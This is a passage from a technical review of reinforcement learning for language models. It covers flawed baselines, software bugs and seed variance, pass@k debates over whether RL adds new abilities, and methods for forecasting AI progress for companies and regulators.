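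The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a random-reward run as a control. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training to measure what a model can already do. In one test, random text replaced the questions, and results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt alone can apparently bring out behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

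### A software bug in the baseline

An unfair baseline can also make an established use of reinforcement learning look less effective than it is. The standard recipe for reasoning models is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In 2025, several papers reported better results from "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two in a single stage. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of that advantage to errors in the supervised baseline.

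The larger error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces, adds up the changes computed from each piece, and then updates the model. When users moved part of this work from the GPU to the CPU, DeepSpeed used only the first piece and silently dropped the rest. The mixed-policy methods ran on other software, so the bug weakened only the baseline.

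The second bug was in a library called OpenRLHF, which averaged the averages of different pieces of text without accounting for their sizes. Suppose one piece has 100 units of text with an average error of 1, and another has 900 with an average error of 2. The correct average is 1.9, but the software would get 1.5, which gives too much weight to text in the smaller piece.

Fixing both errors raised the supervised model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0, close to the 53.8 that Limozin and colleagues got with independent software. Much of the lead of another method, SRFT, came from a poorly chosen learning rate in its baseline, and better settings cut that lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

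| Average on mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixed-policy method | 53.2 | 21.5 |
| Corrected supervised fine-tuning | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |

The corrected results are averages of three complete training runs. Reinforcement learning added 4.8 points for Qwen and 9.8 for Llama over a properly trained starting model, so its gain survived a fair baseline here, but the gain from the newer methods did not. SRFT still had the best average on tests outside mathematics, at 62.5 compared with 59.9 for the standard recipe.

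Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of the five mixed-policy methods, with one seed each, and took the other scores from the original papers. They note that a mixed-policy stage might still help if it started from a correctly trained supervised model, which none of the papers had tried.

### The same training with different seeds

Testing a model repeatedly doesn't show how much its score would vary if someone trained it again. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B three times on its own answers, keeping those that agreed with a majority vote. Its score on 60 questions from AIME 2025 and 2026 changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. They sampled 128 answers per question, which reduces the standard error of each score to less than half a point, so the differences between runs come mainly from the training. Training on answers from a stronger model added 13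 to 16 points in every run.

Strictly speaking, these runs used supervised fine-tuning, since the model only imitated the answers that won the vote. Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the vote as the reward, and on AIME all three runs collapsed into endless repetition. In one run, the collapse did not show in the majority vote's accuracy on the training problems, which rose from 77.9% to 85.1% while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

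They also ran the same tests on an untrained copy of the model. With one answer per question and a temperature of zero, the copy failed nine of 200 MATH-500 problems in the second evaluation that it had solved in the first, and solved six that it had failed. Most of these changes came from the way the software processes several requests together. Changes of this size after real training would therefore not be evidence that the model had learned or forgotten anything.

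### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model would gain if researchers trained it directly on the test questions. They define the Oracle Performance Gap as

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}},$$

where $P_{\text{test}}$ is the test score after training on the test questions and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the test score after training on the usual separate set. A large gap means that seeing the test helps a lot. These are the results for an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B:

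| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 68.8 | 88.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, training set | 74.0 | 91.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, test set | 74.0 | 91.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, training set | 42.0 | 75.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, test set | 64.2 | 79.0 |

The gap is almost zero for reinforcement learning. For supervised fine-tuning it is 35% on MATH, but this comparison is weak because the fine-tuning made the model worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that an unseen test set is no longer enough to measure generalisation. When they trained models on problems of a single difficulty level, the models trained on easy problems did badly on hard ones, but an average over all levels hid this.

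The small gap in their main result can also be read more favourably, as a sign that the improvement on MATH did not come from memorising answers during reinforcement learning. A reward of 0 or 1 gives very little information about the correct answer, so a model can't easily memorise a test from such rewards. This doesn't rule out that the model had seen the problems in its original training.

The largest gain in the paper, from 52.2 to 75.2 on a healthcare exam, HeadQA, may be measured against a faulty baseline. For both model sizes tested, the starting score and the score after supervised training on the test set are the same to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

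### Small open models and the frontier

These experiments mostly trained open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using modest amounts of computation. None tested reinforcement learning as the leading AI companies use it, so they do not show that it fails for frontier models. Those companies train far larger models on a wider range of tasks, and they publish too little for outsiders to repeat the comparisons.

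The amount of training may matter as much as the size of the model. In Interconnects, Lambert guessed that post-training used 1 to 3% of the total computation for OpenAI's o1 and 10 to 30% for its successor, o3. He expected training on that scale to teach models new behaviour, whereas the small academic runs mostly brought out what Qwen could already do.

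## Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

Pass@1 rises whether training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. A higher pass@1 therefore can't show whether Lambert was right that small academic runs mostly bring out what a model could already do. To tell the two effects apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and compare how many problems it solves at least once.

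### How to estimate pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ sample answers and count the number $c$ that are correct. Simply using $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives a result that is too low on average. The standard estimator is instead the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct answer:

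$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ samples from $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose $k$ wrong ones. With ten samples, two of them correct, there are 120 groups of three, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. So pass@3 is 64/120, or 0.53. The simpler method would give 0.49.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k for larger k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 0.05 to 0.45, but its average pass@64 falls from 0.96 to 0.50. The base model has the higher pass@k when k is 14 or more.

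A fall in pass@64 doesn't prove that an ability has disappeared. If the trained model still solved the second problem once in 200 attempts, its pass@64 would be 0.64 and its pass@1,000 would be almost 1.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They used Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of these models trained with reinforcement learning, mostly by other research groups. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and used the same sampling settings. They allowed 128 or 1,024 attempts per mathematics problem, depending on the test.

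The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 problems and none of the others.

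Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. These answers were similar to those the base model was already most likely to write. The check covered only two problems, with 16 answers from the trained model to each.

In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

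| GRPO training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points.

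Yue and colleagues overstate their results when they say that base models consistently score higher than trained models at large $k$. Three of the six training algorithms they compared scored slightly above the base model's 69.1 on the new problems at 256 attempts, and all six scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500. On the new problems, the algorithms more than doubled pass@1 but changed pass@256 by no more than about two points in either direction.

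By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek's R1, clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning on that scale creates new ways of reasoning.

### Two smaller tests from 2026

Another approach is to take the problems that a model gets right only after reinforcement learning and give the original model more attempts at them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found 29 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The original model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

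This test was easy for the untrained model. Du and colleagues counted a problem as unsolved if the model got it wrong when it always chose the most likely next word. With ordinary random sampling, the model solved these problems on 23.5% of attempts. We can conclude little from this result about problems that a base model solves once in a thousand attempts.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a run with Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The fall amounts to one problem, since the base model solved 20 of the 30 test problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but describes it as decisive only for his own set-up. He also estimates that establishing a two-point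 gain would take far more than one run.

Verma also looked at which tokens (words or parts of words) the training had affected. He took the base model's answers to 32 mathematics problems and compared each token's probability before and after training. The 5% of tokens where the base model had been most uncertain accounted for half of the total change.

### The decisions behind the gain

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a small share of tokens could produce the improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but compared the two models' most likely next tokens at every step. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token.

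The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, yet pass@1 reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain. Some of this gain came from the first word, which was nearly always "Alright" when the trained model answered. Making the base model start with the same word raised its score to 13.2%, and the trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points.

The later choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, the base model's score fell to 4.5%. When the base model started with the same opening word but used its own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, it scored 14.7%. The benefit therefore depended on which token was chosen and where in the reasoning it appeared.

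These results are also evidence against the common description of reinforcement learning as "sharpening", if that means favouring answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly using a sampling method that strongly favours such answers. It raised the MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for reinforcement learning, and did not consistently improve scores on AIME. A likely answer can still be wrong, and reinforcement learning uses rewards that indicate which answers are right.

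With 256 attempts, the base and trained models scored about the same, at 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination of the two reached 67.5%. It probably does outperform the trained model (the 95% interval for its lead is 0.8 to 11.0 points), but the interval for its lead over the base model includes zero. Zhang and colleagues say their findings do not establish that reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

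### Can training move the limit?

One reason why training might not reach new problems lies in GRPO itself, which compares several answers to the same problem. If all of them fail, they all receive the same reward and the algorithm learns nothing from the comparison. For a group of $G$ answers, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

With eight answers per group, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, but 0.8% for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Training on the harder problem therefore contributes almost nothing, though practice on easier problems may still help the model solve it.

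Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get round this. They used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model to imitate a teacher model's solutions to a few of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated the procedure three times, with 20 to 43 teacher solutions in each round.

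Cai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with a teacher raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. They also report that the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed.

This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning because the training also used a teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger one, and Cai and colleagues do not report a run that used only the teacher's solutions.

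The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-8B solved 23% of AIME 2024 and 12% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, and their method raised these figures to 50% and 33%. Zhang and colleagues measured 68% for the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base on four years of AIME problems. The test conditions differed, but part of the gain may come from a faulty baseline, as in several studies in the previous section. The count of 538 also looks too high, because it includes 86 unsolved problems for one of the five models, while that model's published scores imply 53.

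Longer training might also move the limit. Du and colleagues found that a short training run mainly taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to put its answers in the required format. They reproduced most of that effect without training, by strengthening the model's internal signals for features such as step breaks. When they continued training for 2,000 more steps, its accuracy, measured regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

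That is an improvement in mathematics as well as formatting, but Du and colleagues did not report whether the untrained model could solve the same problems with more attempts. Verma leaves open whether ProRL, which uses longer training, more varied tasks and periodic resets, can expand what a model can do. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell with longer training, but they used a single set of 2,000 problems.

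### Agents that search for information

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that the answer is different for agents that use tools. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first search for the director's name and then use the result in a second search. Making more attempts with only one search each cannot replace that second search.

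They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using a search tool and gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions that required linked searches, the base model had a slightly higher pass@1 (0.363 compared with 0.335). The trained agent overtook it at around four attempts and led by 0.81 to 0.77 at 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

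The trained agent leads at 64 attempts because it solved five questions that the base model did not, while the base model solved one that the trained agent did not. If each of these six questions had been equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. A second set of search questions also split five to one in the trained agent's favour. On mathematics problems without the search tool, each model solved three that the other did not. The combined result from the two search sets is harder to attribute to chance, but all the results come from one trained agent.

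The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. It shows that reinforcement learning at least preserved abilities that fine-tuning reduced. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems. On the linked searches, the reinforcement learning agent solved nine questions that the copy failed, while the copy solved only one that the agent failed. The copy also produced only about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the agent.

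Zhai and colleagues conclude that the trained agent gained abilities the base model lacks "at any sampling budget". But a base model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6%. They also say that training reweighted strategies the base model already had, which fits poorly with the idea that the base model could never have succeeded.

### Is one success in a thousand attempts an ability?

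Zhai and colleagues formally define an agent's abilities as the problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition includes almost everything. Language models normally give every next token some probability, so any model will eventually write any short proof unless the sampling software excludes unlikely tokens. An Atari agent that presses buttons at random would also eventually play a perfect game of Pong, so by this definition DQN gained no new ability from its training.

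Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only successes within a limited number of attempts, up to about 1,000. This is a reasonable measure of what a model could do with help, but the cut-off is a judgement about how many attempts are practical. It also matters whether someone can recognise the correct answer, as a programmer can by running 1,000 candidate programs through a good set of tests. A student with 1,000 different answers to a mathematics problem can't tell which is right, and a majority vote won't help if the correct answer appears only once.

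Lucky guesses are another difficulty, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. Guessing also favours models with more varied answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, while the trained model gave 8.0.

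Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had valid reasoning on five of six problems and the trained model on four of six. Base models also caught up in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing probably inflates the AIME scores at large $k$, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

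Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "capability". The first is whether a model can solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Yue and colleagues, Verma, and Du and colleagues (in their test of 29 problems) use this meaning when they argue that reinforcement learning adds little. Cai and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues also use it, but report that reinforcement learning raised the limit on what models can solve. The second meaning is how reliably a model succeeds in the one or few attempts a user will allow. Du and colleagues found that longer training improved this reliability, and most of the gain that Zhang and colleagues traced to the trained model's decisions is also in reliability.

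### Small errors over long tasks

The difference between the two meanings grows with the length of a task. Suppose one agent completes each step correctly 90% of the time and another 99% of the time. With four attempts at a single step, both succeed almost always, so a pass@4 test would show practically no difference. But if a task has 50 steps and any error ruins it, their chances of finishing are

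$$0.90^{50} \approx 0.005 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

The less reliable agent would need about 134 attempts at the whole task for an even chance of finishing at least once. If the task had 200 steps, the more reliable agent would still finish 13% of the time, while the other would finish less than once in a billion attempts. Training that only made each step more reliable would look like a new ability on any practical test of the whole task.

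This doesn't explain the results of Zhai and colleagues, whose tasks were short and whose trained agent was slightly less reliable on the first attempt. Real agents can also notice and fix some of their mistakes, so their chances of success may fall more slowly. If a program could check every step and allow one retry, the 90% agent would succeed on 99% of steps and match the other agent without further training.

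## Can progress from reinforcement learning be forecast?

Atari provided an early test of whether experts could predict progress in reinforcement learning. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey in which 352 machine learning researchers answered questions about when AI would reach 32 milestones, two of which involved Atari.

The first question was when an AI system would outscore professional game testers on all Atari games without using game-specific knowledge. The 38 researchers who got this question gave it a 50% chance of happening within 8.8 years, or by early 2025. The second was when a system would outscore human novices on half of the games after only 20 minutes of training play. The 33 researchers who got that question gave it a 50% chance of happening within 6.6 years, or by early 2023.

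Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) judge in *Forecasting AI Progress* that DeepMind's Agent57 reached the first milestone in March 2020, about five years earlier than forecast. Grace and colleagues had made that forecast by averaging the researchers' probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a curve to each researcher's 2016 answers and took the median of the curves' parameters, so that extreme answers would matter less. This method gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by late 2033, which would make the experts wrong by more than 13 years.

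The experts did better on the milestones taken together. By Zhang and colleagues' method, the 2016 answers implied that AI would reach about four of them by the start of 2022, with a 95% interval of one to seven. It reached two, including a win against top professionals at poker.

### Did anyone reach the 20-minute milestone?

EfficientZero, whose median score passed the human reference on Atari 100k in 2021, may have reached the second milestone, but its published results are not enough to tell. Atari 100k has only 26 games, and half of the usual 57 means at least 29, so even a win on every game would fall short. Half of the 49 games in the DQN study that the survey question cited would take only 25 wins, and the survey did not specify which list to use. The 26 games also leave out some of the hardest, such as Montezuma's Revenge, so a result on them can't be treated as a result on the full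 set.

The other terms of the question are also hard to check against published results. Twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames, less than a fifth of EfficientZero's budget, and results tables normally show only the score at the end of training. The human reference score comes from a professional tester, and the survey did not define a novice. Forecasters could therefore reasonably disagree about whether AI reached the milestone in 2021 or nobody had run the test.

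Both could settle a question such as "Before 2023, will anyone publish an agent that trains for 72,000 frames on each of these 57 games and beats these novice scores on at least 29 of them, averaged over five runs per game?" The question would come with the list of games, the novice scores and the emulator settings.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar change when they repeated the survey in 2019. The 2016 survey had asked when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to. The 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. This is easier to check, but the answer also depends on whether anyone tries. Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that were important, easy to understand and possible to judge as met or not, but found that they could not always have all three.

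### A faster trend since 2024

Another way to forecast is to measure a trend and extend it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each language model. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

In data from 1 September 2026, the best score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and by 6 points a year among other models. A gain as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take about 17 months at the reasoning models' rate and 40 months at the other models' rate.

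The two rates partly reflect different periods. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the slower line covers March 2023 to February 2025 and the faster one covers September 2024 to June 2026, with less than six months of overlap.

A line through noisy data can also seem to bend by chance. In an earlier analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI tested for this using the 17 models that had set a record on the index. It compared one straight line with two lines joined at a break, and tried 5,000 dates for the break. The date that left the smallest errors was 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

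Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two measures that penalise extra parameters:

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ln L + k\ln n.$$

Here $L$ measures how probable the data are under the fitted lines, $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of data points. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. The break lowered the first term by about 9.2. Its two extra parameters added 4 points to AIC and 5.7 to BIC, so the broken line scored better by 5.2 points on AIC and 3.4 on BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

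This is fairly good evidence that the pace changed. But 17 points is a small sample, and searching over thousands of dates may give the broken line more freedom than the penalty accounts for. Epoch AI also compared the broken line only with a straight one, so a gradual acceleration might have fitted just as well.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curves, including several that speed up gradually. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict later results, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main test was how well a curve predicted the following six months. This guards against overfitting, because curves that fit noise usually predict badly.

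The test covered four measures: the index, a combined score from mathematics benchmarks, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, and the time horizon estimated by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On three of the four, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the gradual curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't give a precise growth rate.

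WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and AI companies have deliberately tried to improve. Progress may have been slower in work such as writing a legal argument or managing a project, where no program can check whether the result is right.

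### Did reinforcement learning cause the speed-up?

AI companies began to use much more reinforcement learning at about the time the trend changed. In the same months, they also let models use more computation on each answer, and models began to write out their reasoning. A change in the index can't show how much each contributed.

The early date of the break is only weak evidence that something other than reasoning models started the acceleration. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. But the test required the lines before and after the break to meet, which places the break too early if scores jumped when reasoning models arrived. Separate lines fitted to the September 2026 data do show a jump of nearly 5 points. Extended backwards, these lines meet in early February 2024, seven months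 before the first reasoning model.

Two DeepSeek models allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as V3 and released the two less than a month apart. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on the index. The gap equals about a year of progress at the slower rate, and better pretraining can't explain it. Reinforcement learning, R1's longer answers and the worked examples in its training could all have contributed. To separate their effects, researchers need experiments that vary one of them at a time.

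### An S-shaped curve for one training run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, varied the amount of reinforcement learning while keeping the starting model and the training problems fixed. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. Every 100 training steps, they measured its average success rate on 1,000 problems they had kept out of the training. They found that this rate follows an S-shaped curve:

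$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the success rate after computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the success rate would approach with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model's success rate starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and is halfway between the two after 2,000 GPU-hours. The table shows the success rate for two values of $B$.

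| GPU-hours | $B = 1$ | $B = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 54% |
| 16,000 | 57% | 60% |

With $B = 2$ the model is behind at 1,000 GPU-hours and ahead at 4,000, so a short comparison could pick the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice, where larger batches of problems and longer answers slowed early progress but led to higher ceilings. Korkmaz's ranking of Atari agents similarly changed with the amount of data.

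Their most ambitious forecast was for a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out roughly the first 1,500. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the success rate levelled off near 65%. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the success rate up to 45,000.

These results are impressive, but the forecasts extended runs already under way by a factor of two or three, rather than predicting a large run from a separate small one. The forecasts also depended heavily on the type of curve fitted. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, was fitted to the same first half of the run and gave a ceiling of 100% when the fit began at 1,500 GPU-hours and 74% when it began at 5,000. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times.

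The ceiling applies to one training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of an early version of their recipe from 52% to 61% by computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision. A forecast made before that change would have been about 9 percentage points too low, however well its curve fitted. They also estimate that differences in the ceiling of up to 2 percentage points may be noise, but they base this on only three repeated runs.

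A good forecast of this success rate may also be of little use for predicting results on other tests. The 1,000 problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In some runs with small batches, the success rate on these problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled.

### Forecasting from both stages of training

Khatri and colleagues' curve must be refitted for every new starting model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that also covers pretraining. Testing many combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning would take too much compute with ordinary language models, so they used chess. They pretrained small models on the moves of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward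 only if it found every move of the solution.

The rule uses pretraining loss, which here measures how badly a model predicts the moves in games it has not seen. For a model with $N$ parameters that has trained on $T$ units of text, the rule is

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, $C$ is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score when $C = C_{\text{ref}}$. The second adds $g$ points for every tenfold increase in $C$.

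Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest reference amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at the largest. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope of improvement and the logarithm of the amount of text.

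The straight-line rule can hold only over a limited range. If a model solves 40% of puzzles at the reference amount and gains 8 points per tenfold increase, the rule predicts 104% after eight such increases. Shen and colleagues derived the line as an approximation to the middle of the S-curve, and used it because most of their runs were too short to show where the curve would level off. They could estimate a ceiling only for their 20-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, where strong models were already close to the maximum, the relationship between slope and pretraining did not hold.

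When the researchers left out one run at a time and supplied that run's actual pretraining loss, the rule predicted the missing results well. This tests the rule within the range of their data. They also used it to calculate the best division of computation for models of up to 2 billion parameters, though the largest model in the reinforcement learning runs had 680 million. The rule assigns a larger share to reinforcement learning as the total budget grows, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

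Because of a software problem, a setting that should have helped the models handle longer sequences did not take effect in the middle stage of training. Correcting it helps small models most, so the estimated effect of model size might change if Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with the correction.

The same pattern appeared in mathematics with 14 versions of a one-billion-parameter language model, each taken from a different point in its pretraining. Because all 14 were the same size, this test can't confirm how the rule depends on model size. The rule also covers only pass@1. For the larger chess models, pass@16 barely rose with reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly, while more pretraining often improved it.

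### What a usable forecast needs

A forecast needs a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the index and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the September 2026 data, the same two models scored 153.1 and 153.3, reversing their order. The changes are well within the margins of error, but they could decide a bet on which company was ahead. Forecasters who use the index should therefore specify which version will be used to judge the outcome.

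A forecast also needs the amounts of data and computation behind each score, because a trend over time depends on how fast companies increase them. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation adds 5 points and companies manage one a year, so the score rises by 5 points a year. If the next tenfold increase takes three years, progress drops below 2 points a year, although the training method works as well as before. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in computation from OpenAI's o1 to o3, which came out four months apart, and no company can keep up that pace for long.

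Forecasting data should also include failed runs. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its early progress would not have predicted this. Someone planning a large run needs to know how often similar runs collapse, as well as how the successful ones improved.

Trends based only on record-setting models have a related weakness. Models that fail to set a record do not affect the trend line, so a long wait for the next record does not lower the forecast until that record arrives. Claude Fable 5 set the record on Epoch AI's index in June 2026 with 162.5, and no later model in the September data beat it, though the trend line had risen to about 165 by then. Dorner's fits to record-setting Atari papers had the same problem.

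The forecast should include a range. For a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027, Epoch AI's trend gives a score of 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The interval is as wide as nearly nine months of progress at the current rate. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the scores and in the slope of the line, but assumes that the trend stays straight.

Finally, a forecast should extend no further than its method has been tested. Epoch AI's curves have been tested between six months and a year ahead, and the S-curve at two to three times the computation already used. A company planning a run ten times as long as its last one would therefore have to treat the S-curve's prediction as a guess.

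## What must a measure provide before regulators and AI companies can rely on it?

A company that misjudges a training run wastes money on it. A regulator that relies on a bad measure can miss a dangerous model and scrutinize a harmless one. Companies also know which number the regulator uses and can act to change it, a problem most forecasters don't face.

Governments want early warning that a dangerous ability is coming, thresholds that trigger duties such as safety testing, and a way to check that companies are keeping to agreed limits. A rough trend can serve as a warning if it arrives in time. A threshold needs a number that a developer can work out before release, or nobody will know that the duty applies. Checking limits is hardest because the number must stay accurate even when a company would gain from distorting it.

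In an early paper on sample efficiency, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe considered what would happen if AI systems needed much less data. They concluded that large, data-rich firms might gain as much as small ones or more, so small firms wouldn't necessarily catch up, and that the effect on misuse depends on how much defences improve. Dorner cites their point that better efficiency could open up new uses in robotics to many people, because data there is scarce. But a government can't use a doubling time on Atari to predict when robots will be able to work in a warehouse.

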